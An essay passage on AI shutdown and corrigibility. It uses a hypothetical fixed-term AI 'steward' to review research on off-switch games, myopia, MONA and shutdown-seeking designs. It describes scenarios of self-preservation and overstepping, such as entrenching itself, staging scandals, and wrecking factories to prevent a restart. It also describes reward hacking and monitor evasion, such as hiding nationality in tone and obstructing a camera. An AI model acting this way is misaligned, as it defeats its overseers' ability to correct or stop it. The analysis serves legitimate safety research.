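In the earlier examples, a large enough gain outweighed any particular penalty for seizing control or bonus for stopping. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to regulate AI shutdown, describes a general proof of this by Benavoli and colleagues, from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). An ordinary numerical scale can't express the rule that an AI must never disobey a shutdown command, because the penalty for disobedience would have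 to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The rule needs a "non-Archimedean" scale, on which some values exceed every multiple of others. In practice, the designer would have to give stopping lexical priority, meaning that the steward's other goals matter only between options that do equally well on stopping.

Lexical priority has a serious drawback if the AI applies it to probabilities. Suppose the steward's first priority is to make overstaying as unlikely as possible. A plan with a 0.0001 chance of overstaying then beats one with a 0.0002 chance, even if the first plan causes a famine. Since two plans will almost never have exactly the same chance, the steward might never get to its lower priority of governing. Designers could instead restrict its actions, by telling it never to knowingly exercise authority after T. But that rule would let it build an electricity network in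 year 30 that nobody else could run. Building the network makes a later overstay more likely, but the rule allows it because it isn't governing after T.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) develops the idea of ranked priorities in more detail. Its agent has five separate scores, for deference to people, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact on the world and finally its task. The scores are weighted so that a higher priority overrides a lower one even when the agent's estimates are somewhat wrong. The task score has an upper limit. If a task can never earn more than 50 points, a penalty of 51 outweighs anything the agent could gain from an action that is certain to violate a higher priority. The fixed-date sum has a similar limit, but the score of a steward that cares about an unlimited future does not.

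According to the paper, the designers would still have to teach the agent accurate measures of each value. An error in measuring a value with absolute priority would be serious, because no lower-ranked value could correct it. If the steward had learned that "deference" meant keeping the ministers of the day happy, it would put their happiness above everything else.

A rule of conduct also doesn't change the steward's concern for the future. The steward will not govern in year 51, but it may still prefer a future that follows its plans, and the unamendable constitution secures that future without breaking the rule. The designers would need another rule to prevent this. Still, a rule of conduct seems to me the most promising way to get the steward itself to leave, because it doesn't require the steward to agree that leaving is best.

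### Keeping its word

The steward might promise on its first day to leave on its last, and value keeping the promise. People often keep promises because breaking them would cost them other people's trust. Anthropic's constitution partly defends honesty this way. It says Claude talks to so many people that it is in an "unusually repeated game", in which a dishonest act that looks harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the later ones. For a steward, this reason is weakest on the last day, because it won't need people's trust after it leaves, or if it can stay by force. So it would have to value promise-keeping for its own sake.

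Anthropic also asks Claude for stricter honesty than most people practise. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, such as saying it loves an unwelcome present, and honesty should work almost like an absolute constraint. A steward that met this standard could not promise to leave while secretly planning to stay. But the standard applies to sincere statements, and a steward with a moving horizon could make the promise sincerely in year 1 and break it in year 50, so it also needs to keep its promises.

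Ordinary faithfulness has exceptions. Most people would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch if they passed somebody drowning on the way. A steward that expected a famine after its departure would seem to have a much better excuse, and the excuse would look more compelling the more the steward cared about the people of year 51. If designers allow no exceptions, the promise becomes another absolute rule of conduct, except that the steward owes its departure to somebody who can release it from the promise. People could then legitimately keep a good steward, but the steward would also have a reason to seek release, much as an in-office steward seeks renewal.

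### The off-switch game

An uncertain steward might want people to decide whether it stops, because they know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this idea. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is U. The robot wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the plan and let her either allow it or switch the robot off.

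If the person is rational, she allows the plan exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, so the robot expects

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over what the robot thinks possible. The right-hand side is the best it can do without asking. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad.

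Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates it with a robot considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The robot believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value in the range equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If it asks, she agrees with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. The robot asks because Alice can stop a booking she doesn't want, not because it has an instinct for obedience.

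This depends on the robot wanting what is best for her in the first place. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building an AI that tries to serve a person's utility is itself a difficult open problem. The result also depends on the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They model a person who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

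Δ = σ²R − |μ|C

where R measures how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the plan's true value, and C is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. So the robot defers when it is very unsure and she is a good judge, and it stops deferring when it is confident or she is not. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot that is certain what a fallible person wants never does best by deferring to her.

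Even a rational person may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a person who wants to delete some files with an AI's help. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the AI knows which version its code will work on. If the versions don't match, running the code can crash the computer. The paper shows that the best joint strategy may be for the AI to sometimes act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational. After fifty years in office, a steward would know a great deal about the country that the public did not.

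Designers can't simply make the steward as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has, which for a steward is enormous.

### When the steward has learned enough

Uncertainty about what people want may not make an AI accept its expiry either, because the AI can resolve that uncertainty itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI that is unsure which of several goals is right and believes that people know. Suppose a steward thinks people want one of two very different things from the century after T, with equal probability. A compromise would be worth 40. If the steward leaves, people will pursue the one they want and achieve 60. If it instead refuses to stop, it could study people until it knows which future they want, then use its superior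 skill to bring that future about, for a value of perhaps 90. Even if resistance reduces that value by 2, refusing to stop is by far the best choice.

If the steward can foresee in year 20 that it will want to act alone once it has learned everything, it already has a reason to protect itself from being switched off. Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help. Arbital notes that an AI with nothing more to learn will average over the remaining possibilities and act on the average as though it were certain.

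The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a deliberately silly version, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is certain about the paperclips but unsure of the colour, so it has a reason to consult people about the colour.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the paperclip AI started with the wrong range of possibilities. If an AI's initial beliefs include what people really want as a possibility, and it learns well, it will come to know what they want, and its decision to stay might then be good for them. It might also learn that they strongly prefer to govern themselves, and leave for that reason. The reply is fair, and Arbital accepts much of it, agreeing that if designers knew how to choose initial beliefs that reliably led to the right values, they could largely leave the AI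 to act on its own. But people who want an end date want it partly as insurance against having chosen those beliefs badly, because an AI that has learned the wrong lesson from fifty years of evidence will be just as confident as one that has learned the right lesson.

### Misleading answers

A steward may stop deferring well before it has learned everything. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, changes the hotel example so that the robot believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Then Neth supposes that Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε. The robot might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. The value of asking becomes

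40.5 − 41ε

which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate, as the same calculation shows for wider and narrower doubts:

| What the robot thinks the plan is worth | Value of acting at once | Value of asking, if answers are reliable | Error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
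| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

A steward that has spent decades learning what people want will move down this table. In the last row, it acts alone if even one answer in ten thousand is misleading.

It might still be eager to hear what people think. Neth stresses that deferring differs from learning because a robot that defers has to accept the answer. If Alice's answers mislead 2 per cent of the time, the robot in the middle row loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a related problem with their own game, in which the robot learns only from the person's decision about the switch. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

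Neth also questions whether an AI would always want to learn. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to an agent that maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid information because it might be misleading. A realistic AI can't do all the calculations exactly, so it should allow for some chance of updating badly, and Neth shows that allowing for this chance can make refusing free information rational.

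Neth grants that a robot can reasonably ignore an answer it has good reason to distrust, if its initial beliefs were sensible. But the approach was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and they now have to specify the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. Neth also sees little reason to assume that failures of deference would be rare, and a single one could be irreversible. Neth borrows Russell's example of an AI that is confident in a plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, although the plan will permanently turn the sky orange.

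A scheduled expiry is a poor fit for deference even if none of these problems arises. In the formula for Δ, R measures how far the decision to stop the AI depends on whether stopping it is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch-off that doesn't depend on this to a lightning strike. A date that arrives however well the steward has governed has an R of 0, and it always overrules a steward that would rather stay, so C is 1. If the steward thinks another term is worth 5 points more than leaving, then

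Δ = σ² × 0 − 5 × 1 = −5

and no amount of uncertainty changes the answer. The people who chose the date did know something about what they wanted, but the steward has had fifty years to take that into account. To give an uncertain steward a reason to stop, people would have to look at its record and decide at T whether it should go, which would replace the fixed date with a renewal vote.

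## Would a short-sighted AI avoid the problem?

Much of the trouble with the steward comes from how far it looks ahead, so designers might try to build one that hardly looks ahead at all. A myopic agent considers only the outcomes of its current step or episode, where an episode is a bounded period of activity over which trainers score a system. If its expiry always comes later than the outcomes it considers, it may have no objection to expiring.

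Suppose the steward takes one step a day, and let r(t) be its reward for day t. On day t, an ordinary agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

r(t) + γ r(t + 1) + γ² r(t + 2) + …

An agent that is myopic per step maximises only r(t), which is the same as setting γ to 0. An agent that is myopic per episode maximises r(t) + … + r(m), where m is the last day of the current episode. If episodes last thirty days, then on day 10 the agent maximises the total reward for days 10 to 30 and ignores rewards from day 31 onward.

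A steward that would give up a good year 3 for a better year 40 is not short-sighted in any useful sense, even if we call its whole fifty-year mandate a single episode. The fifty-year sum does have the same form as the per-episode score, with m at about 18,250 days. But a short episode protects people because few schemes can succeed before it ends.

A steward that is myopic per step, with each step lasting a day, would not campaign for its own renewal. If people vote tonight on whether to keep it from tomorrow, campaigning takes effort today and helps only on later days, to which the steward gives no weight. It also loses nothing if people cut its power at midnight. If they cut it at noon, the steward still has half a day's score to protect, although a whole day is worth only about 0.0008 points at the earlier figure of 0.3 points for each year in charge. People should therefore stop a myopic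 steward between steps, or between episodes if its myopia is per episode.

A myopic AI could still value any kind of outcome, though, as long as it fell within the AI's short horizon. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. For example, a steward whose goal each day was to hold office that day would be perfectly myopic. It would do nothing today to stop people from removing it tomorrow, but it would fight anyone who came to remove it today.

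### Successive agents that reason alike

The essay's main example is an agent with a button that adds 1 point to its reward in this episode and subtracts 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it every time. The goal in the essay is an agent that presses reliably, because refraining has the same structure as deception, in which a system gives up some reward now to get more later.

But each agent also inherits the result of its predecessor's choice. If the agent presses in every episode, it gets 1 − 10 = −9 points each time after the first. If it never presses, it gets 0. If the agent knows that its predecessor ran the same program and faced the same decision, it can infer that its predecessor probably made the same choice it is about to make. Refraining then looks 9 points better than pressing within the present episode alone, so the agent refrains even though it doesn't care about its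 successor. The essay calls this kind of cooperation superrationality.

The resemblance doesn't have to be perfect. Let ρ be the probability the agent assigns to its predecessor having made the same choice. By this reasoning, pressing is worth 1 − 10ρ and refraining is worth −10(1 − ρ), so the agent refrains whenever ρ is above 0.55.

The argument fails under causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, because the predecessor has already acted and pressing adds 1 point whatever it did. The argument holds under some rival theories, in which an agent should choose as if deciding for every copy of its program. A series of one-day stewards that followed one of these theories could become dangerous. If each spent an hour securing its successor's position because it expected that its predecessor had done the same, the series would entrench itself much as a single long-lived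 steward would.

Contributors to LessWrong debated a proposed AI that makes as much money as possible in one day and then shuts itself off. One argued that the owner would start a new copy the next morning to keep the balance growing, and that today's copy earns more if yesterday's set up a profitable trade. Another objected that yesterday's copy gains nothing by helping. Today's copy can also look at what its predecessor did, take the benefit and leave nothing for tomorrow's.

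Suppose each agent runs for one day, earns 10 from ordinary trading, and can spend 1 preparing a trade that will earn its successor 5. A series of selfish agents earns 10 every day. A series of helpful agents earns 9 on the first day and 14 on each day after that, which averages 13.95 over a hundred days. But one selfish agent in a helpful series earns 15 on its day, so the objector was right that an agent earns more on any given day by defecting. The first contributor answered that helpful agents still get better one-day returns on average, so training that rewards one-day returns should be expected to produce helpful agents. This contributor added that helping is irrational under causal decision theory but rational under some alternatives.

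An owner could run a different agent each day, so that none could infer its predecessor's choice from its own, but the owner would then lose the extra earnings. *Open Problems with Myopia* instead considers giving agents a deliberately "dumb decision theory", which always defects against its own copies. Such an agent must also be certain which agent it is. Suppose pressing the button took 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thought it had more than a 10 per cent chance of being one of those later agents would have a selfish reason not to press it, and a steward restarted each morning from the same saved copy might well be unsure of the date. Causal decision theory meets most of the essay's requirements, but an agent using it may see that it would do better under another theory and rewrite itself. One reader of the essay felt a sense of doom about relying on AIs that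 become more capable than people in many ways but stay dumb in a few.

### Cooperation without any reasoning

An agent doesn't need a theory of cooperation to end up cooperating with its successors. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested very simple learners on a game that each one plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
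|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner with a discount factor (γ) of 0 counts only the current reward, so it should defect, and learners trained by a plain method did.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the learners often cooperated, even though each one's learning rule still ignored the future. Each learner was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so it can't have reasoned about its successors. Selection favoured learners whose earlier moves had left them well placed when they were scored.

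Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without a population. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, the learner settled into cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting gains half a point once, then loses half a point at every further step. Its estimate for defecting soon falls back towards its estimate for cooperating, and it may switch back.

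A government could reproduce the population experiment by accident. Suppose it ran a hundred daily stewards in a hundred provinces and every month replaced the worst with copies of the best. Each steward might be myopic by design, but the survivors would tend to be those whose early work had improved their results by the end of the month, and that work could include entrenching themselves.

Krueger and colleagues propose rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's cooperation go to another learner. This cut cooperation to near its ordinary level in the game, but it didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had produced faster and larger changes in users' interests. Rotating stewards among provinces might help in the same way, though provinces affect one another far more than separate copies of a game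 do.

### Short episodes and longer goals

These experiments concern what training rewards, which may differ from what the trained system ends up wanting. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two senses of "episode". One is the unit trainers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The other is the period over which training punishes a system for neglecting consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, that period can't exceed six months, because consequences after 1 July can't have affected any update to the system. The two often differ. For example, training a language model to predict the next word fragment also rewards it for computations that help it predict later ones.

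Even when trainers measure the period correctly, the system's goal may extend past it. Carlsmith suggests that goals don't come with time limits by default. A system given five minutes for each math problem could learn to want the problem solved, and might still want that after the five minutes are up. Similarly, evolution has been running for only a few billion years, yet some people care about what happens in a trillion years.

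Training also puts some pressure on the system not to pursue long-term goals. If it spent its five minutes writing an appeal to the world to solve the problem within the next century, it would score badly, and training would discourage that behaviour. Trainers can look for such behaviour by offering a system a choice between a small gain within the episode and a larger one after it, then penalising it for choosing the later gain. Carlsmith thinks this could work well on a system that doesn't yet understand that it is in training. A system that does understand might take the small gain to keep its long-term goal from being trained away.

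He also doubts that a system would learn its limit in calendar time. In training it might count simulated steps, words or mouse clicks, and trainers can pause a simulation or run it at any speed. A steward that learned to finish within a certain number of steps might reach its limit in year 12 or year 300.

The last day is especially hard to train for. As one LessWrong commenter noted, a system that stops successfully is off, so it can't learn from the result. Trainers can get around this in a simulation by recording the stop, scoring it and updating the system before they restart it. But then the steward would have been trained only on stops that were followed by a restart. The real end date comes once, and if the steward gets it wrong, people may be unable to correct the mistake.

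*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) bears on part of this question because it studies how far a language model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders preferred a compact way of writing Python loops while another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred ordinary loops, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. The difference between the copies' code shows how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over the other authority's. Over a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, this difference tended to grow, while the model's preferences among the other authorities changed much less. In a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise, the late version's honesty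 also depended far more than an earlier version's on what it thought the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues did not set out to measure how far ahead the model's goals reach, and their definition covers two motives that differ in this respect. A model that values a good grade for its own sake may have a goal that ends with the episode, but one that wants the grade to avoid being modified or to gain influence later has a goal that extends beyond it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of questions that follows from the same research, describes the second kind of model as pleasing its overseers now to accomplish something else later. Nobody will train the steward again after T, so a model of either kind that had stopped on time in every test because it expected a grade for stopping would no longer have that reason to stop when its mandate ends.

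### Governing one day at a time

If designers did produce a steward that cares only about today, it would never start a reservoir that takes five years to build. It would neglect the future even more than a fifty-year steward does in its final years, so it is unclear whether anyone could use it to govern.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an early design that avoids the question by isolating the AI. A myopic agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The two exchange text, the operator awards points, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent's text can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when the agent can no longer earn points for that episode, so gaining power outside the room would not raise its score.

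The agent has to learn this. It might instead learn a model in which its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory, and somebody outside could be tricked into changing that number later. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models that need little memory during an episode, because they assume that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes more. They prove that if this preference is strong enough, the agent will very probably have no goals outside the room and will earn at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The proof applies only in the limit of infinite experience. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) offers informal arguments about the agent's behaviour before that limit and says the design is not practical.

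A small version of the shutdown problem remains inside the room. If the operator opens the door early, the agent gets no points for the rest of the episode, so it has a reason to keep the operator talking. The agent could advise a government but not serve as a steward, because a steward has to act on the world before its points are settled. Its advice would also only need to convince the operator, so it would be correct only as far as the operator could spot errors.

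Demski describes another way to get useful work from a myopic system. Designers could reward each action according to its long-run value, as a well-designed AI with a long horizon would estimate it. Done perfectly, this gains nothing, because the myopic system would behave exactly like the long-horizon one, mistakes included. Demski therefore suggests having people score possible actions. They would score curing cancer high and kicking puppies low, and the system would do what scores well now without planning further. He cautions that the system may have to learn to plan ahead internally to predict what people will approve of, and it would then no longer be myopic.

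Officials' approval could give the steward a reason to prepare for the future, which its objective does not. If training successors lowers its score by 0.01 points today, and officials who expect to need them add 0.05 points for the work, the steward will train them, although it has no stake in year 51. It would build the reservoir for the same reason. But if the officials liked having a steward, they might also approve of steps that led to its renewal, perhaps without noticing the connection.

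### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step i, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

rᴵ(a) + rᴬ(a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps never feed back into the choice. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

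In the first test, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The graders checked that the test cases were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write test cases so simple that almost any code would pass. It scored highly in training but did badly on better test cases the researchers had held back. The MONA version scored lower in training but did better on the held-back cases, even though both versions got the same feedback at each step. The researchers had first told the model to be a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

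The second test concerned loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor hardly ever caught it. The MONA model did about as well as possible without nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers changed the applicant's stated nationality.

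The third was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, after which the camera would detect it and end the episode. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole for double the reward. The one-step agent pushed in a single block, as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, under the method's assumptions, the agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, though it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval at the current step. This is an improvement for a steward, because it removes any reward for spending years preparing to stay. But the two tests with language models had only two steps each, while a fifty-year mandate with daily steps has over 18,000. The proof also covers only what training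 encourages, and a model may pick up goals in other ways.

The overseer must judge each action before seeing how it turns out. When the researchers instead let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval, the hidden messages came back, because the frozen copy also responded to the tone. Officials would therefore have to score the steward's decisions on their apparent merits rather than their results, which is nearly the opposite of how voters judge a government.

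A one-step hack is also still possible. The programming model could write code that recognised the expected test cases and printed the right answers. Each step therefore has to be too short for the agent to do anything unacceptable within it. A day may be far too long for a fast and capable steward, and officials could hardly approve its decisions minute by minute.

### What short sight costs

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn under MONA, since no overseer would have approved of it in advance. An agent trained this way could still surpass people, because recognising a good plan is easier than inventing one, but it would not learn to prefer plans whose merits its overseers can't see.

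This matters little if people wanted the steward as a tireless civil servant. But if they wanted it because people govern badly, relying on officials' approval defeats the purpose, just as splitting the mandate into small jobs would. The officials could consult a prediction market or a team of researchers, but then they would have to make sure those advisers shared their goals. In the loan test, for example, traders who noticed the hidden signal would bet that the model was about to score well, and the overseer would then reward the model for cheating.

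Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. The method then counts the actual rewards of the next few steps and relies on approval for the rest. In the grid test, a longer horizon made the camera trick more likely, but it also helped the agent do its job when the approval was inaccurate. With moderately inaccurate approval, some horizons still gave good performance without the trick. A government would have to find the right horizon for its steward without being able to see every trick the steward had learned under a longer one.

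Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the loss of performance. That loss would matter most for a steward like Goertzel's nanny, whose job includes suppressing dangerous AIs built by others. Those AIs could plan years ahead, using strategies that no official would understand, while the nanny could learn only the countermeasures that officials had the foresight to approve.

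## Can an AI be made indifferent to its ending, or made to want it?

A steward that can't plan past today can't do much of what people wanted it for. Other proposals leave its foresight alone and change how it ranks its own shutdown. Designers could compensate it for stopping, make stopping its goal, or train it to have no preference about how long it runs. These proposals were mostly designed for a shutdown button that somebody might press at any time, and some of them work quite differently when the AI has known the date for fifty years.

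The steward with the fixed-date sum gains nothing by staying, at least on its last day, so it has the least need to be made indifferent to its ending or made to want it. These methods matter more for the steward with the open-ended sum, which at the end of year 50 values another century in charge at 30 points.

### Paying the AI to stop

Utility indifference compensates an AI for whatever it would lose by shutting down. Armstrong proposed the idea, and Soares and colleagues developed it for the shutdown problem. They give the AI a normal objective, U_N, and a second objective, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The AI's score is

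U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + θ if somebody presses it

where θ is a correcting term:

θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

Both averages assume that the AI does as well as it can from then on. If the steward expects 30 points from another century and shutting down earns 1 point under U_S, θ is 29, so stopping is also worth 30. If the steward later expects 45 points from the century, θ rises to 44. A fixed bonus for stopping could be too small or too large, but θ adjusts to keep the two options equal in value.

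The formula also shows what goes wrong. Let p be the probability that somebody presses the button. The AI's expected score is then

(1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed] + p × (E[U_S | pressed] + θ) = E[U_N | not pressed]

Since p has dropped out, the AI gains nothing by changing it, as intended. But its whole score now depends on the cases in which nobody presses the button, so the AI plans as though nobody ever will and may delete the button's code as useless.

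The AI can also raise its score by choosing which cases count toward the average. Suppose the coming century's harvests are equally likely to be good, making U_N worth 40, or bad, making it worth 20. If pressing the button doesn't depend on the harvests, the AI expects 30 points. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the harvests turn out bad, the average includes only the good cases, so the AI expects 40. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

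The steward can't use this trick with a fixed date unless people can postpone it, because the date arrives whatever the harvests are like. But a fixed date makes the compensating reward hard to calculate. That reward depends on what the steward would score if it didn't expire, and if expiry is certain, there are no such cases to average. If the steward thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its expiry will fail, its entire score depends on the cases where it fails, so it would govern for fifty years as though it were not going to expire. Designers can instead have it plan for an imagined world without an end date, like the counterfactual planner, but that planner doesn't prepare a handover.

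The compensation also has to be exact, as it does for losing a renewal vote. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be much harder to train an AI with precisely the right weighting than one that simply wants to shut down.

### Making shutdown the goal

In their own proposal, shutting down is the AI's only final goal, and people put obstacles between it and the shutdown button. One version keeps the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An AI that can't hack has to earn access to the safe by completing tasks. An AI that learns to hack opens the safe and turns itself off, where an AI with another goal might have used the skill against people. The goal therefore also works as a tripwire, which shuts the AI down automatically when it develops a dangerous ability.

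Goldstein and Robinson chose shutdown partly because it is easy to define and reward. Designers could define it as computer usage below some threshold, or put a button in the training environment and reward the AI for pressing it. The AI might learn to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, in which case it would disconnect the button and press it forever. Rewards that are always negative might prevent this. Martin, Everitt and Hutter linked such rewards to the wish to shut down in 2016. If the AI receives a negative reward at every step and zero once it is off, it does best by stopping.

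The goal also has an advantage over filling a cauldron. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking its work, as the broom can after the cauldron is full, so it has to take any extra precautions beforehand. Goldstein and Robinson add that goals with a deadline, such as making a thousand paperclips before 2024, may be especially unlikely to lead to endless checking, although an AI that is unsure of the date might still keep checking.

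A steward is a poor candidate for this design because it needs the abilities that the safe is supposed to detect. An AI that runs the power stations could probably find its off switch on its first day. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable AI may shut down immediately, and they would take this as evidence that people aren't yet good enough at designing its surroundings. That view is sensible in a laboratory, but it would be less reassuring to a government that had just handed over its ministries.

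Suppose people keep the switch out of reach and promise to use it at the end of year 50. The steward now welcomes that date, but it would welcome an earlier one just as much. If it thinks the promise has a 0.9 chance of being kept, and a major scandal in year 1 has a 0.95 chance of getting it switched off, it stages the scandal. Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because of this kind of manipulation. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is safe, since the AI ends up off and people can try again. They also suggest a "slow shutdown", in which people respond to misbehaviour by cutting the AI's computing power to just above the level that counts as off. Doing the job then becomes a better way to get shut down than misbehaving. Slow shutdown would work better on their example, an AI that draws pictures of animals, than on one that allocates the grain.

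In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) gives the AI a secondary objective to pursue if it can't shut down. The AI runs inside two sandboxes, which are enclosures that restrict what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak and has an off switch just outside it, while the outer one is as strong as possible. Any ability that would worry people should also let the AI out of the inner sandbox. For instance, people could set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as it visited the site. An AI with unrestricted web access could then get itself shut down immediately.

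Conitzer also sketches a proof that people who follow this approach would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

- Below every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People finish testing an AI somewhere between those levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the switch at once.
- People then stop building stronger ones.

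Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and offers the proof mainly to show how much could go wrong. People who want a steward have already given up the last assumption, because they intend to build and use an AI with dangerous abilities.

An AI that stays in its sandbox for years might still shut itself down at a bad time. Conitzer imagines people becoming dependent on it before it works out how to shut down. A steward that solved its puzzle in year 31 would suddenly be gone, with nobody trained to replace it. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI will solve either immediately or never.

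### Wanting to be off only after the date

Designers could keep the steward from seeking an early shutdown by giving it an objective that changes at T. It would maximise its sum of good years until T, and the probability that it is off from then on. Before T it would have no reason to stage a scandal, and after T it would have a positive reason to stop, which the plain fixed-date sum doesn't provide. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe a similar 2022 suggestion by David Dalrymple that an AI's objective could make it prefer shutdown after a certain time. They think such a timer would help, but doubt that any period is both long enough for the AI to be useful and short enough to be safe. If they are right, the steward's fifty years, which is long enough to be useful, may be too long to be safe.

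The greater danger may come just after T, when the steward has all the power it has accumulated and a new goal. People might want to restart it, as Goertzel suggests doing with the nanny. Suppose an ordinary shutdown leaves a 0.9 chance that nobody ever restarts it, and wrecking the factories that make its chips would raise that chance to 0.99. A steward that wants to stay off forever would wreck the factories. Thornley and colleagues warn that an AI of this kind could do serious harm to make sure nobody turns it back on. An AI with unusual views about personal identity might go further. Goldstein and Robinson consider one that regards all its copies and near-copies as itself, and might try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off.

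Conitzer wants the AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly". We can model "quickly" by making permanent shutdown worth 100 points and subtracting 1 point for each day of delay. Stopping at once is worth 90 points. If wrecking the factories takes thirty days, it is worth 99 − 30 = 69, so the steward leaves them alone. But it could also spend a minute starting another program that wrecks them later. Conitzer lists spinning off other AI systems among the things a shutdown-seeking AI might do to ensure it succeeds.

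A better repair is to score only whether the steward is off at the end of the first day after T. Being restarted in year 60 then wouldn't affect its score, so it would have no reason to stop people from restarting it. It could still take excessive precautions to make sure it is off that evening, but treating some level of certainty below 100% as good enough, like the satisficing rule for the broom, would remove most of the reason for them. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it is "asleep", especially if it has other goals to return to. The steward has no other goals, provided its sum of good years really has ended.

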